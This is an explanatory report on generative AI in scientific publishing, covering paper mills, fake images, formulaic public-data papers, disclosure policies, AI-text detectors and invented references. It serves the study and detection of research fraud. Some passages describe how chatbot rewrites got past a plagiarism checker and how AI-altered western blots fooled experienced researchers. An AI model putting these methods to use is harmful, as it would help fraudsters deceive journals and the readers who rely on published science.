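A paper counts towards the 89% whether AI wrote all of it or tidied one paragraph. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of Discussion sections and 32% of Methods sections in December 2025, so authors seem to use AI more to interpret and present their results than to record what they did.

If nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI, most fake ones would probably show them too, even if AI had nothing to do with the fraud. This makes the CNRS's remark that all or part of the fake articles come from AI much weaker evidence that AI contributes to fraud.

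Widespread AI editing does not necessarily mean that the research itself has changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers about 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. It looks beyond vocabulary, at whether topics within each discipline have become less varied and whether papers were organised differently after 2022. It concludes that language models have not yet transformed science, although it accepts that they have made scientists more productive.

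### Whether authors who use AI write more

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured that productivity. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To learn what AI writing looks like, they had a version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the words in the originals and the rewrites.

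The researchers counted an author as an AI user from the first preprint whose abstract showed a strong enough trace of AI. They then measured how the number of preprints that author posted changed afterward, relative to similar authors who showed no such trace. They left out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result.

After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The size of the increase varied with the method used to detect AI, but it stayed positive in all the checks.

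Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the increase. Authors chose whether to use it, and the ambitious or hurried may have been quicker to do so. An author can also only be counted as a new "AI user" in a month when they post a paper, and the more papers they post, the more chances they have of showing a trace of AI. Recorded adoption will therefore tend to coincide with busy periods even if AI has no effect. Because the detection relied on abstracts, it missed people who heavily edited the AI's text and couldn't tell which of several co-authors had used it.

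AI very likely still has some causal effect, because writing takes so much of a researcher's time. But the effect measured here is too small to explain the rise in arXiv submissions. If every author there had adopted AI between 2024 and 2026 and produced 36% more papers, submissions would have risen by 36%, but they rose by 96%. Either the newer tools save far more time than GPT-3.5 did, or something else is also adding papers. The study's data end in June 2024, before most of the surge, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later models to have much larger effects.

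### When good prose stops being a clue

Editors with many manuscripts and little time used to rely on the quality of the writing as a quick way to judge a paper. This was never fully reliable, but a team that described its work precisely had probably been careful with the rest of it.

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds. They scored each text's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among papers with them. They found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, where they used reviewers' scores instead of publication to measure quality.

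This shows that, among AI-assisted papers, the more elaborately written ones did worse, but not that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The researchers favour the explanation that elaborate AI prose often hides weak research. Another possibility is that some reviewers recognise the style and mark it down regardless of the quality of the research. Either way, editors can no longer count impressive prose in a paper's favour. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely on the author's reputation and university, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI might otherwise help.

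### What authors gain

According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, more than 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English, which puts researchers who are not native English speakers at a disadvantage in writing papers, answering reviewers and building careers. A language model can correct their grammar and make their sentences clearer at almost no cost.

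Authors who are not native English speakers seem to use AI more and to gain more from it. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most people are. Estimates ranged from 28% for the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea. The real gap may be smaller because, as Kobak and colleagues suggested, native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting words that chatbots overuse.

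In Kusumegi's study, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more preprints on arXiv after adopting AI and 89% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with names the researchers classed as Caucasian, at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if English had been holding good researchers back. So some of the extra papers that worry the CNRS come from capable people who previously could not write them, or could write them only slowly.

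AI may also widen what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted it were 12% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. This is mild evidence against the fear that chatbots lead researchers to the same few well-known papers.

AI can suggest ideas much faster than anyone can run the experiments to test them, which limits how much authors gain. If AI gives a hospital team fifty promising questions about sleep, the team still has the same number of patients to study.

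### More papers without any fraud

Much of the new volume may involve no fabrication. Gault quotes a post in which arXiv complains about papers including "thin papers of narrow scope", salami papers and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small share of authors for taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality work.

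AI makes salami slicing particularly easy. To turn one study into three articles, the hospital team once had to write three introductions and three discussions around much the same methods. A chatbot can now write the extra ones in minutes, which removes most of the work that discouraged slicing while the reward for it stays the same.

Avasthi defends small papers, arguing that the full-length article is an arbitrary unit left over from print and that a single figure, a failed experiment or a small improvement to a method can help another laboratory months before a polished paper would appear. This is a good argument for sharing small results but a weaker one for presenting each as a paper, because every submission needs some human attention (arXiv's September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets) and employers may count each paper as an achievement.

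"More Versus Better", a 2026 editorial by Gartenberg and colleagues in the management journal *Organization Science*, examines how journals have fared since authors began using language models. According to Spinak's summary, it concludes that AI, combined with the incentives set by funders and by publishing agreements, is pushing academics to produce more research rather than better research, reducing readability and depth of thought. This is close to Larivière's diagnosis but gives technology a larger role.

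Volume can be a problem even when the work is good. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, openly credited to an unreleased AI model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

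Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors and corrected 14 others, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). That is just over 2% of the 722 papers, but one day is little time to look for mistakes in so many. Even at one paper a day, a specialist would need about three working years to read them all. For comparison, arXiv was receiving about 1,350 papers a day from around the world.

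Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, can establish that a formal proof is correct without a person reading every line. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, understand why the proof holds and connect it to the rest of mathematics. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

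Torres mentions a warning that the next mathematics paper mills will produce correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. Checking for errors would not stop these papers, so editors would have to decide whether anyone needed them.

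## Paper mills, invented data and fake images

Paper mills produce research papers in bulk and sell places on their author lists. After its Open Science Day in 2025, the CNRS described them as "now driven by generative artificial intelligence". But *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) dates the first reports of such businesses to the 2010s, and much of what researchers know about them comes from papers made with older and cruder methods.

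### How a paper mill works

In some places, many hospital doctors who need a publication to be promoted but have no time for research get one dishonestly. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write theirs, or writing for others.

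The mill often starts from a template. If it has a manuscript in which a molecule slows the growth of lung cancer cells, it can make a new paper by changing the molecule and the type of cancer and keeping most of the sentences. It invents the measurements and edits or reuses old images. The new paper may name chemicals that could not have worked in the experiment, or its discussion may not match its results.

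Reused images can reveal which papers came from the same source. Richardson and colleagues grouped 2,213 papers into clusters based on the images they shared. Papers in the same cluster tended to appear with the same publishers at around the same time, as one would expect if a mill used one stock of images for each batch. When papers share an image, at least some of the experiments did not happen as described, yet publishers had retracted only 34.1% of these papers.

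The mill then sells authorship, sometimes to people who have never met. Scancar and colleagues cite research by Anna Abalkina on a Russian mill that sold publications to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. The price can depend on the journal's impact factor. Some mills also appear to sell citations, which they can supply by citing their customers in the next batch of papers.

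Honest authors send a manuscript to one journal at a time, but a mill may send it to several at once and keep trying until one accepts it. This wastes the time of the editors and reviewers at the other journals.

Some mills get help from inside the journal. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could check whether any editor had accepted more later-retracted papers than chance would explain. They also looked at critical comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Of the 45, 25 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group sent most of their own manuscripts to each other. Carelessness, or working in a field that mills target, could explain an editor's high count of retractions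 but would less easily explain these patterns.

Brokers connect mills and customers with journals. Richardson and colleagues followed one called ARDA, which guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the Scopus database dropped some of them, ARDA replaced them. Many articles in these journals were off-topic, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

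### What generative AI changes

AI makes manuscripts much cheaper to produce. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable*, a reply to Richardson's study, that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review stays expensive.

Papers written from a template used to share nearly identical sentences, but a language model can word each one differently. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested this by having chatbots rewrite published health papers. They changed the group of people supposedly studied, adjusted the numbers to match, and corrected the text by hand. Each paper took about two hours. They ran the three rewritten papers through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many publishers use. It found overall similarities of 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source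 exceeded 5%, the level the researchers treated as a warning sign.

Three papers are too few to show how often the method works, and the team did not submit them to a journal. Still, two hours was enough to get past a check that many editors rely on. A paper mill could use the same method to send differently worded versions of one study to several journals, so that duplicate-detection software would miss them.

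Chatbots can also invent a table of measurements or write the code to analyse a public dataset. Image generators can draw a new picture for every paper, so a paper mill no longer has to risk being caught reusing old ones.

The later steps, finding customers and getting papers accepted, depend less on technology. AI does not make editors easier to bribe, for example. It may even reduce the mills' sales, because a doctor who can get a passable manuscript from a chatbot has less reason to buy one. Mills and brokers that can guarantee publication should be the least affected, since a chatbot cannot offer that.

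### Tortured phrases

Before chatbots, people often hid copied text with software that replaced words with synonyms. The software did not recognise technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness" and "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor". *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave these substitutions their name. A researcher who knows a subject's literature is very unlikely to rename its central idea, so the phrases are good evidence that something is wrong.

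Cabanac and colleagues found an unusual number of them in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal. The median time from submission to acceptance there had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. They also found reused images and citations to works that did not exist, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

Cabanac then built the Problematic Paper Screener, which looks for tortured phrases and other signs of fraud. It checks 130 million papers every week for nine types of clue, according to *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, an article he co-wrote. To find tortured phrases, it searches the text for entries on a list that had grown to about 4,000 by early 2024 (Swart and Cabanac, 2024, *Year after year*). One entry is "glucose bigotry", for glucose intolerance.

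A person then has to read the flagged paper, because some phrases have innocent uses. "Enormous information" may be a bad substitute for "big data" or just an ordinary description. Papers about tortured phrases also set off the Screener, and *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicted that it would be flagged too. Researchers can use PubPeer to discuss papers that fail the human check.

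The Screener had flagged more than 12,000 papers by January 2024 and 18,582 documents by the time of *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Many come from conferences. Swart and Cabanac found 172 conference series that had published such papers in at least two different years, including one that published 75 over eight years. Reviewers who read these papers with any care would surely have noticed the problems.

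A language model is much less likely to make this mistake, because "artificial intelligence" is far more probable than "counterfeit consciousness" after a passage about computers that learn. The three papers that Maupin's team made with chatbots contained no tortured phrases. The Screener can still find older fakes, but a drop in the number of new ones it finds won't mean fraud has declined. Cyril Labbé, one of the three researchers who named the phrases, works on detecting fraud more generally. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Scientific fraud*, which presents his work, tools for hiding fraud leave their own signatures, and each kind of fraud needs its own detector.

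### The rat and more convincing fakes

The rat that the CNRS mentions at the start of its September 2026 article comes from *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway*, a review of research on sperm stem cells by Guo, Dong and Hao (2024). All three worked in a department of spine surgery. They submitted the review to *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* on 17 November 2023. The journal accepted it on 28 December and published it on 13 February 2024.

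One figure showed a rat with a penis taller than its body, surrounded by labels such as "testtomcels" and "dck". Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* reported that the paper's authors had disclosed making the picture with Midjourney, an image generator. Readers shared the picture on social media, and Frontiers retracted the paper on 16 February, three days after publishing it.

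The fraud specialist Elisabeth Bik wrote in Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* that neither the editor nor the two reviewers seemed to have looked at the figures. But according to the publisher's *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes, the authors ignored the request, and the journal published the article anyway.

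The rat picture is a poor example of the fraud the CNRS is worried about. The article reviewed other people's research, so the picture did not falsify the authors' own experiments, and they declared their use of AI, which Pique says is the ethical thing to do. The case shows that a journal can publish obvious nonsense, but it is little evidence of how often authors use AI to deceive.

A similar case followed in November 2025, when *Scientific Reports* published *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a paper on using AI to diagnose autism. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports that the paper's infographic contained the words "Medical frymbial" and showed human legs poking through solid objects. Two reviewers seem to have missed these errors in two rounds of review, according to No Breakthroughs' *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*. The editor took nine days to add a warning, as Emory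 ScholarBlogs' *Medical Frymbial* notes, and the journal retracted the paper in December.

Readers caught both pictures because they were absurd. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested fakes meant to be believable. They took 52 real images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, in which the darkness of a band indicates how much of a protein a sample contains, and the others showed tumours from laboratory animals. In April 2026, the team asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to change each image to support the opposite result, for example by reversing the trend in a protein's level. This usually took five to ten attempts.

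They then showed the real and altered images to 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience. On average, the researchers judged 50.5% of the images correctly, about the same as guessing. They labelled 38.5% of the fakes as fake, but also 38.5% of the real images. The best of three commercial detectors did better. Given a random pair of one real and one fake image, it would score the fake as more suspicious about 79% of the time, which is still too unreliable for an editor to accuse anyone based on its result.

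Luo and colleagues threw away failed attempts and tested only two kinds of image, so their result does not mean every AI fake will pass as real. Reviewers can also ask for the original, uncropped files, which the participants did not have. But someone with no image-editing skills can now produce a result that experts can't recognise as fake by eye. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), experts said detectors were struggling to keep up with the scale and complexity of the problem.

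### How many papers come from mills

The lowest estimates given at the CNRS's 2025 meeting were that 1% to 3% of articles come from paper mills. Of the nearly five million articles published a year, that would be roughly 50,000 to 150,000, many times the 10,000 or so that publishers retracted in 2023. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of 3% for biology and medicine. Paper mills' share of submissions ranges from 2% to 46% depending on the journal, partly because mills return to journals that have accepted their work before.

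Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 papers that specialists had already identified as suspicious. They calculated that the yearly number of such papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of publications doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase about 100-fold over a decade, while the whole literature would grow by about 60%.

The growth may be partly because more people are looking for fraud. Richardson and colleagues accept that organised fraud could always have been common and only recently come to light. They also think most mill papers remain undetected. The New York Times (2025) reported their estimate that the real number may be 100 times what they had identified, which would be more than three million papers. Scancar and colleagues cite a much lower figure of just over 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years. Nobody has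 a complete list of mill papers to check either number against.

To avoid depending on what specialists had happened to find, Scancar's team trained BERT, a language model, to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. They trained it on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to mills and an equal number that they presumed to be genuine. The model then screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 9.9% as similar to the retracted ones. The yearly share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to 15.4% in 2022. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% that year.

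In two tests on papers with known labels, the model caught 87% of mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of the presumed genuine papers in one test and 1% in the other. If 100 out of 1,000 papers came from mills, the model would catch 87 of them, but at the 4% error rate it would also flag 36 of the 900 genuine papers. About 30% of its 123 flags would be wrong.

The flagged share can therefore differ from the share of mill papers. If the error rates from the tests hold for the whole literature, a flagged share of 9.9% implies that mills produced between 7% and 10% of the papers. The lower error rate looks more plausible, at least for the older papers, because the model flagged only about 1% of them in total.

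The model's reported error rates may understate its errors on recent papers, however. The team chose its genuine papers mainly from top journals, Nordic countries and Taiwan, so it never tested whether the model could distinguish mill papers from ordinary papers by Chinese laboratories in modest journals. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, which suggests to them that it was not simply recognising a Chinese style of writing. But about 90% of all the mill papers in the tests must also have been Chinese, because 47% of the combined test set was Chinese and few of the genuine papers were. The high share of Chinese papers among the misses is therefore weak evidence about whether the model treats honest Chinese authors fairly.

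Whatever the exact share, almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started it. They did not start the general growth in papers either. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the retracted papers in the training data mostly date from 2013 to 2023, and older fakes may look different and go undetected.

The number of flagged papers fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have become stricter, that PubMed, the database they used, had not yet listed all recent papers, or that mills had switched to new templates with the help of AI. If mills did switch, a model trained on the old templates would miss much of their recent work. The fall therefore does not prove that AI has had little effect.

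### Papers made from public health data

Paper mills can download real data for free instead of inventing it. One source is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which aims to recruit about 10,000 people every two years for interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests. According to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, such a respected source gives a paper instant credibility, and groups seem to be searching the data for any two variables that correlate.

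The latest NHANES survey has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. At the usual 5% significance threshold, around 12,000 of these pairs would appear related even if none were. Each could become a paper titled "The association between X and Y".

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each linked one factor in NHANES to one health condition. Of these, 28 linked depression to factors such as vitamin C, blood pressure or an overactive bladder. Each of the 28 reported a statistically significant result, but only 13 results remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

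Some authors also used only part of the data without explaining why. One paper on diabetes and a measure of inflammation covered 2003–2018 and another covered 2017–2020, although diabetes data were available for 1999–2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results can easily produce a false link.

Maupin and colleagues looked for NHANES papers that examined the same factor and the same condition in the same population. They found 411 published between 2021 and July 2025. Six of these, published within a year, examined chronic kidney disease and the same measure of diet and lifestyle. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) widened the search to 36 health and biomedical data sources and found nine where publications had risen well above the earlier trend.

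| Papers counted | Up to 2022 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-factor NHANES papers (Suchak and colleagues) | about 4 a year (2014–2021), 33 (2022) | 82 (2023), 190 (2024, to 9 October) |
| Duplicate NHANES studies (Maupin and colleagues) | 3 (2021), 12 (2022) | 198 (2024) |
| Papers using the nine datasets (Spick and colleagues) | 7,655 (2022) | 23,005 (2025) |

Spick and colleagues estimate that the number of papers in 2025 exceeded the earlier trend by 11,577, about half the year's total. From 2022 to 2025, the number of papers from the nine datasets tripled, while the number of genomics publications, which they used for comparison, grew only 1.4-fold.

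The timing fits an effect of AI, but less closely than the table suggests. Suchak's figures imply 11 single-factor papers in 2021, so the number tripled in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT, and then grew at a similar pace. Papers using each dataset also rose sharply at different times: NHANES in 2023, a US database of drug side effects in 2024, and two others mostly in 2025. If chatbots were the only cause, the increases would probably have come closer together. Authors probably found that a formula worked with one dataset and then tried it on the next, with AI making each attempt quicker.

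Much of the growth came from China. Of the papers that Suchak's team found, researchers in China wrote 2 of the 25 published before 2021 and 292 of the 316 published from then on. But the growth in papers using TriNetX, a database of patient records, came mainly from the United States. The number of these papers with a last author there rose from 205 in 2022 to 1,309 in 2025, and many were written for conferences and came from medical schools.

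These papers can mislead readers even if every number in them is real. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. In a more careful analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for diet and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them and the careful one had 2.

The misuse of public data is awkward for the CNRS, which promotes open research data as part of its response to the crisis. In *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) argue that open data protect against fraud, because others can check the results, but also supply material for mass-produced papers. Using public data badly is not fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Selling authorship of the resulting paper is dishonest, but the sale leaves no trace in the text. Spick and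 colleagues admit that they cannot distinguish a mill's papers from those of many separate researchers who each needed a publication and used a chatbot.

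## Undeclared AI text and invented references

The CNRS accepts AI-written text if authors declare it, "in the greatest detail" as Pique puts it. It holds them responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts AI wrote.

Responsibility is easier to enforce than disclosure. If a paper contains a false statement, a reader can point to it and the author has to answer for it, whether or not AI wrote it. Enforcing disclosure requires showing that the author used AI without declaring it, and a carefully edited text contains little evidence of that.

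### What journals require and what authors declare

Publishers take a similar position to the CNRS. In 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors both issued guidelines that bar AI from being listed as an author and require authors to declare its use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in *PNAS*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

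Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, report that publishers differ on which uses of AI authors have to declare. An author who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar may have to declare it to one journal but not to another, while Pique's "greatest detail" would seem to require declaring it everywhere.

Very few papers disclose that AI helped with the writing. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that did, about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They estimate that in those months about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that more than half of biomedical papers already showed such signs in 2024, the ratio would be over 100 to one at the early 2025 disclosure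 rate.

Some of the authors who did not declare AI use broke no rule. He and Bu looked for declarations in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Their method also cannot distinguish grammar correction from ghostwriting. But even if 36 of every 40 authors had nothing to declare or declared it elsewhere, three of the remaining four would still have failed to declare their AI use.

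He and Bu also found that AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one, and they present this as a failure to curb it. But the policies mostly permit AI and only ask authors to declare it, so a fairer test is whether they lead to more declarations. About two-thirds of the declarations came from journals with a policy, and such journals made up 70% of those studied, so the policies seem to have made little difference. This comparison is rough, because journals differ in size and some policies may have been too new to affect papers already under review.

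He and Bu suggest that authors fear declaring AI use will make reviewers doubt their originality. Not declaring it carries little risk, because an editor can rarely prove that AI wrote a text.

### Proving that AI wrote a text

The best proof of undeclared AI text is a phrase that the author forgot to delete, which Cabanac calls a "smoking gun". One of his examples, "Here is a text rewritten in an academic style", shows only that someone had a passage reworded and didn't reread the result. The Next Web gives a more serious example in its report on arXiv, which now bans authors for a year over such traces. A note in a data table told the author to "fill in with the real numbers". If the author left the table as it was, its numbers are probably invented.

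Authors who reread their manuscripts leave no such traces, so some tools try to recognise AI text from its wording. Inist, the CNRS's institute for scientific and technical information, offers one called aiAbstractCheck. *Extraire de l'information dans la littérature scientifique avec TDM Factory* (Anki and Gaillard, 2025) describes how Inist built it. The developers took real abstracts from Istex, a French archive of scientific literature, generated others with several language models, and trained a version of BERT to tell them apart. Most of the generated abstracts came from small models such as Mistral-7B and only a few from GPT-4, so the detector may do worse on text from current chatbots.

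On two public test sets, the detector had an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the number of AI texts that a detector catches with both kinds of mistake it can make:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. Suppose a test contains 100 AI abstracts and 100 human ones. A detector that catches 79 of the AI abstracts and never flags a human one scores 0.88. So does a detector that catches all 100 but also flags 27 of the human abstracts. Honest authors would much prefer the first detector, but they can't distinguish it from the second by F1 score alone.

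Anki and Gaillard ran the detector on a mathematics abstract and on an AI rewording of it with the same content. It correctly classed the original as human and the rewording as AI, both with the maximum score. But a mathematician who had only asked a chatbot to polish the abstract could have received the same result as one who had the chatbot write it from scratch. According to He and Bu, 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing. They also warn that statistical methods can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI writing.

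Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest authors. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 200 from start to finish. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 180 AI-written manuscripts and 98 of the other 9,800, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. At the same rates, it would wrongly flag about 30,000 of Springer Nature's 3.1 million submissions in 2025. The 1% is also optimistic, because many of the other authors will have used AI to edit their text. An editor could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to ask the authors for their drafts, but not as grounds for rejecting the paper.

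### Why chatbots invent references

An invented reference is better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can look for the work and find that it isn't there.

Without a search tool, a language model writes references as it writes everything else, one likely word at a time. If thousands of papers cite an article, its title appears many times in the training data, so the correct title is also the most likely one. If the article is obscure, or if no article makes the point in question, the most likely words are those common in references on the subject. The model may then combine a well-known specialist's name, the field's usual vocabulary and a leading journal into a reference to an article that does not exist.

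Naddaf and Quill analyse a reference that a chatbot invented in a 2025 experiment. It cites a nonexistent 2022 article about single-session mental health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author listed has published on such treatment, and has published with both of the co-authors listed. The page numbers are plausible for that volume, and the DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication online, starts the way that journal's codes do. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes such references as nearly indistinguishable from real ones unless someone checks them.

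*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises several earlier tests that fit this explanation. In a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the invented references named real journals, and 18% included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of the real ones. In a larger test of GPT-4o, about 90% of the real references were among the 10% most cited papers in their field. The model did best with the references that were repeated most often in its training data.

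Error rates vary widely with the model and the subject. In the experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors, often in the DOI. A 2024 study found rates from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard. These models are now old. Tools that search for papers before answering invent fewer references, but they still invent some. Naddaf and Quill also warn that authors who use a chatbot just to format a bibliography may not notice that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added works.

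Cabanac encountered such an error in early 2026, when Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint on tortured phrases, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. The citing paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told *Nature* that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that someone had added it by mistake while drafting. He said the error did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it in March.

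### How common invented references have become

Some papers cited non-existent works before ChatGPT, as Cabanac and colleagues found in 2021, so a count from a single year proves little about AI. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues compared several years. They used nearly 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. According to Practical Neurology, they checked 97.1 million references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated if they could not find the work in any of these databases, and treated a wrong identifier for a real work as an ordinary error.

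Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The share of papers with fabricated references rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. News reports spoke of a twelvefold rise, but that figure refers to the number of fabricated references. Topaz's team counted 4.0 of these per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, a fourteenfold rise. The average affected paper therefore had about 1.1 fabricated references in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* dates the twelvefold rise to 2023 through 2025, so that figure may leave out the 2026 papers.

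The rise is consistent with the spread of AI, but it does not prove that a chatbot produced any particular reference. Badalova and Mayr (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that paper mills and deliberate manipulation are other possible causes.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found far more invented references with a different method. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, searched for each title in two large research indexes, and matched 95.1% of them. They then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that their software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match, and searched for these in Google Scholar. Some of the titles still missing belong to real works that no database lists, so they treated the share of titles missing before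 language models spread as the normal error rate and counted only the excess.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 in these four collections.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in over three years. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. This excluded 28.5 million references, and invented references are especially likely to lack a working identifier. Zhao's method attributes the whole increase in missing titles to AI, so it would overcount if authors had also started citing more real works that the databases lack. But it also counts a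 title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so it would miss an invented reference that other authors copied. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such phantom entries in Google Scholar.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tools that search the web and compile citations automatically may explain the delay. Papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use also had more missing references, which supports the link with AI.

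Most of the affected papers had only a few missing references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references missing grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half missing grew by only 0.1 points. This looks more like authors trusting a chatbot's suggestions than like wholly fake papers. Much of the problem is therefore probably carelessness rather than the fraud the CNRS warns about.

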